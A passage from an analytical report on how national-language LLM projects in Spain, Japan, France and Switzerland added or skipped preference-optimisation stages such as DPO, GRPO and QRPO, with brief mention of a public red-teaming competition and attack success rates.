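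About 16 per cent of the June pairs train the model to follow exact instructions, a category that earlier descriptions of the mixture did not list separately. The safety prompts now cover twelve kinds of harm, up from nine. DeepSeek-V3 remained the judge.

It is hard to say how much the preference stage helped. In the Salamandra report, harmful requests succeeded against the 7B chat model up to 86 per cent of the time in the two worst categories. For the June version of ALIA, the average success rate was 4.5 per cent across five languages. The models differ greatly in size and were tested on different sets of requests, and the first figure is a maximum rather than an average, so not all of the difference can be attributed to DPO.

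The Spanish team also used DeepSeek-V3 to judge which attacks on the June model had succeeded. If DeepSeek-V3 misses a certain kind of harmful answer in Basque, training won't have discouraged that answer and the test won't detect it. The Icelandic experiments with grammar parsers avoided this problem by using a second parser for the test. The Spanish team reduced the risk by having its annotators write the attacks and check the judge's instructions. The team doesn't report how the June model performed before DPO, which would have been the most useful comparison.

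### Spanish volunteers as judges

Human judgements of ALIA's answers became available during these months through a public competition, which Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation describes in *More than 1,000 people collaborate in the challenge to align ALIA* (2026). In the first phase, 974 volunteers each chose a subject such as defamation, hate or medical advice and tried to make the 40B chat model give a bad answer. They then approved its answer or wrote a better one. They made 29,404 attempts and proposed 1,780 answers of their own.

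In the second phase, 85 people spent two days in Barcelona checking the data and building AI judges that would follow the human verdicts. The prizes totalled 9,000 euros.

Each answer a volunteer proposed could be paired with the one they had rejected, which would make 1,780 preference pairs, or about 2.5 per cent of the June mixture. These would be unusually valuable because ALIA had generated the rejected answers and a person had corrected them. The ministry said it had designed the competition to improve the 40B model, but the June card doesn't mention the volunteers' data and lists only DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Collecting judgements may have been easier than making them reliable enough for training. The volunteers needed no technical knowledge, and the ministry doesn't report anything like the test that PLLuM's annotators in Poland had to pass.

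Public criticism may have encouraged this work. El Español's *El fracaso de ALIA, el buque insignia de Óscar López* (2026) reported in January that the December version had only 174 downloads in a month, although the government had budgeted 10.2 million euros to create the model. The newspaper noted that the call for the competition opened on the same day it collected these figures, and presented the call as an attempt to rescue the project's image. Such criticism can't have prompted the original return to preference optimisation, since the team had already run DPO by then.

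The smaller Salamandra model eventually received preference optimisation too. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's card for a later Salamandra-7b-Instruct, apparently the June 2026 version, describes DPO on a mixture of 73,000 pairs. If so, users of the 7B model waited about 16 months after the report. The undated *IberianLLM-7B-Instruct Model Card* still includes the old Salamandra disclaimer.

### LLM-jp added DPO and then left it out

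The Japanese project LLM-jp came back to preference optimisation much sooner. It began in May 2023 as a study group of about 30 researchers and had more than 1,500 participants a year later. *LLM-jp* (2024) describes the project's first three chat models, all with 13 billion parameters.

Version 1.0 appeared in October 2023 with SFT only. The researchers don't explain why they left out preference optimisation, but they write that the main purpose of this first model was to go through the whole development process as quickly as possible. Developers were then only just learning how to make DPO work well.

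Version 1.1 followed in February 2024. It kept the same base model, improved the SFT data and added DPO. The researchers chose DPO because earlier work had found that it was at least as good as PPO, was more stable and took less compute. They took 12,000 comparisons from Anthropic's English preference set, in which people had judged English answers, and translated them into Japanese with the commercial service DeepL. They published the translated pairs and the training code.

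This quick return suggests that there had been no serious obstacle. The earlier formula gives about three hours on one A100 for DPO on 12,000 pairs, whereas pretraining had used 96 A100s for 26 days. The team needed only a method simple enough to try and a ready-made dataset, without a new supercomputer or any Japanese judges.

Version 2.0, released at the end of April 2024, had a new base model. Its listed fine-tuning data includes no preference pairs, and the description of its training doesn't mention DPO. The researchers documented their data so fully that these omissions are good evidence that they skipped preference optimisation, though they give no reason for doing so.

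None of the usual reasons fits. The translated pairs, the code and the GPUs were all available, and the licence that had allowed the pairs' use in February had not changed. Anthropic's models had written the answers, so the pairs did not depend on the old model. Fear of translationese is also unlikely, since the researchers added 32,702 machine-translated conversations to the SFT data of the same version.

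Two explanations seem more plausible. DPO may not have improved version 1.1 enough to be worth repeating. The researchers may also have found another way to make the model safer, because they added AnswerCarefully, a set of 945 safety examples made for Japanese. These would have served part of the purpose of Anthropic's pairs.

LLM-jp made more chat models after version 2.0, so that version's omission of DPO is weak evidence of the project's later policy. But the omission does show that a team can drop DPO even when it has everything it needs to run that stage again.

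### Swallow's reinforcement learning

The Swallow team had warned users that its models were not tuned to human intent, but it had never promised to add preference optimisation. In June 2025 it was still using only supervised fine-tuning. For *Llama 3.1 Swallow v0.5* (Swallow Project, 2025), it translated users' requests into Japanese and trained the model on answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B.

The Swallow Project's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) describes a new recipe, released that February, in which reinforcement learning follows SFT. The team used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online method similar to the Norwegian one described earlier. The model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, and a program checks whether each final result is correct.

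A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If two of eight answers are correct, the earlier formula gives each correct answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, the rewards are identical and the group provides no training signal. The Swallow recipe includes dynamic sampling, which sets such groups aside.

This stage rewards only correctness, so two correct solutions earn the same reward even if one is in natural Japanese and the other is clumsy or rude. No person or model judges which answer is better, and the problems don't include requests that a model should refuse. Swallow therefore still had no preference stage of its own, although its training now resembled RLHF much more than before.

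Reinforcement learning mainly improved scores on difficult science questions, competition mathematics and programming, which is consistent with what it rewarded. Scores for knowledge about Japan and for translation hardly changed after continued pretraining.

The Swallow team had little incentive to add DPO for conversation. Its two larger models scored 0.889 and 0.894 out of 1 on the Japanese MT-Bench, which the team considers close to the highest level the test can measure. Both models were trained on answers written by GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, and so probably picked up some of the effects of its preference training. The 32B model also started from a finished Alibaba chat model, because Alibaba had not published the base version. A high score doesn't show that the models refuse dangerous requests or write Japanese that native speakers like.

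A lack of computing power can't explain why Swallow didn't use DPO in 2026, because the team had enough for online reinforcement learning, which usually needs far more than DPO. It chose to put its resources into reasoning.

### Lucie and Apertus

Lucie would be the best test, because its developers gave a specific reason for the delay, a lack of time and labour, and announced plans for aligned versions with more partners. It is unclear whether OpenLLM-France has since released one, so Lucie is not yet evidence for or against that explanation.

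If an aligned version of Lucie does appear and the new partners' staff made the comparisons it was trained on, that would support the claim that labour had been the obstacle. If the preferences came from an AI judge instead, that would suggest that the team could have gone ahead with much less labour than it thought, as the Spanish team did.

Switzerland's Apertus did not defer preference optimisation. When EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, its chat models had already gone through both SFT and a preference stage. The team used quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), an offline method that learns from scores for single answers instead of comparisons between pairs of answers.

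DPO needs pairs to cancel the term $Z(x)$. QRPO instead changes the reward so that $Z$ can be computed. It replaces an answer's score with the share of the reference model's own answers that score lower. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the request, so

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right).$$

Because $Z$ is known, a team can train on every answer it has scored. Apertus shows that by late 2025 a public project could include preference optimisation in its first release, as Portugal's AMALIA also did. But EuroLLM-22B came out three months later without it, so this had not become standard practice.

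### What the timing can show

| Project | First chat release | Reason given | First preference stage | Source of preferences | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp (Japan) | October 2023 | None | February 2024, absent again in April | Human comparisons of English answers, machine-translated | 4 months |
| Salamandra and ALIA (Spain) | Early 2025 | None, but a promise to add it | By January 2026, absent in May, back in June | Ratings by DeepSeek-V3 | Less than a year |
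| Swallow (Japan) | By July 2024 | None | None in v0.5 or Qwen3 Swallow | – | – |
| Lucie (France) | January 2025 | Too little time and labour | Unclear | – | – |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | September 2025 | Not applicable | September 2025 | Reward scores | None |

LLM-jp and the Spanish team both came back to preference optimisation, but neither had explained why it left the stage out. The outcome is unclear for the one project that did explain. These histories therefore can't directly confirm or refute any of the five reasons. They do show that a project could return without waiting for native speakers to compare thousands of answers. One team translated existing judgements and the other used a model.

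Five projects are too few for a success rate, and they aren't a random sample. A project that loses its funding after one release has no chance to return to preference optimisation. Teams also have more reason to write about a stage they added than about one they tried and abandoned. If DPO made a model worse, its developers could release the SFT version without mentioning DPO, and outsiders couldn't tell that it had been tried. The gaps in ALIA and LLM-jp are visible only because both teams documented successive versions.

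Projects also gained new funding at the same time as new methods. Between the Salamandra report and the first ALIA chat model, the Spanish team gained a finished 40B model and an openly licensed judge, and it was working for a flagship government programme. Swallow's funding changed too, and the acknowledgements for Qwen3 Swallow include a Japanese AI safety programme that those for the June 2025 model do not. When several obstacles disappear within the same year, we can't tell from the date a project returned to preference optimisation which of them had delayed it.

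LLM-jp's second version is more informative here, because little had changed except the model and the SFT data. The researchers had run DPO two months earlier and could have repeated it with a few GPU-hours, but they didn't. For that release, at least, the decision must have depended on what they expected DPO to achieve or on what else they wanted to do first.
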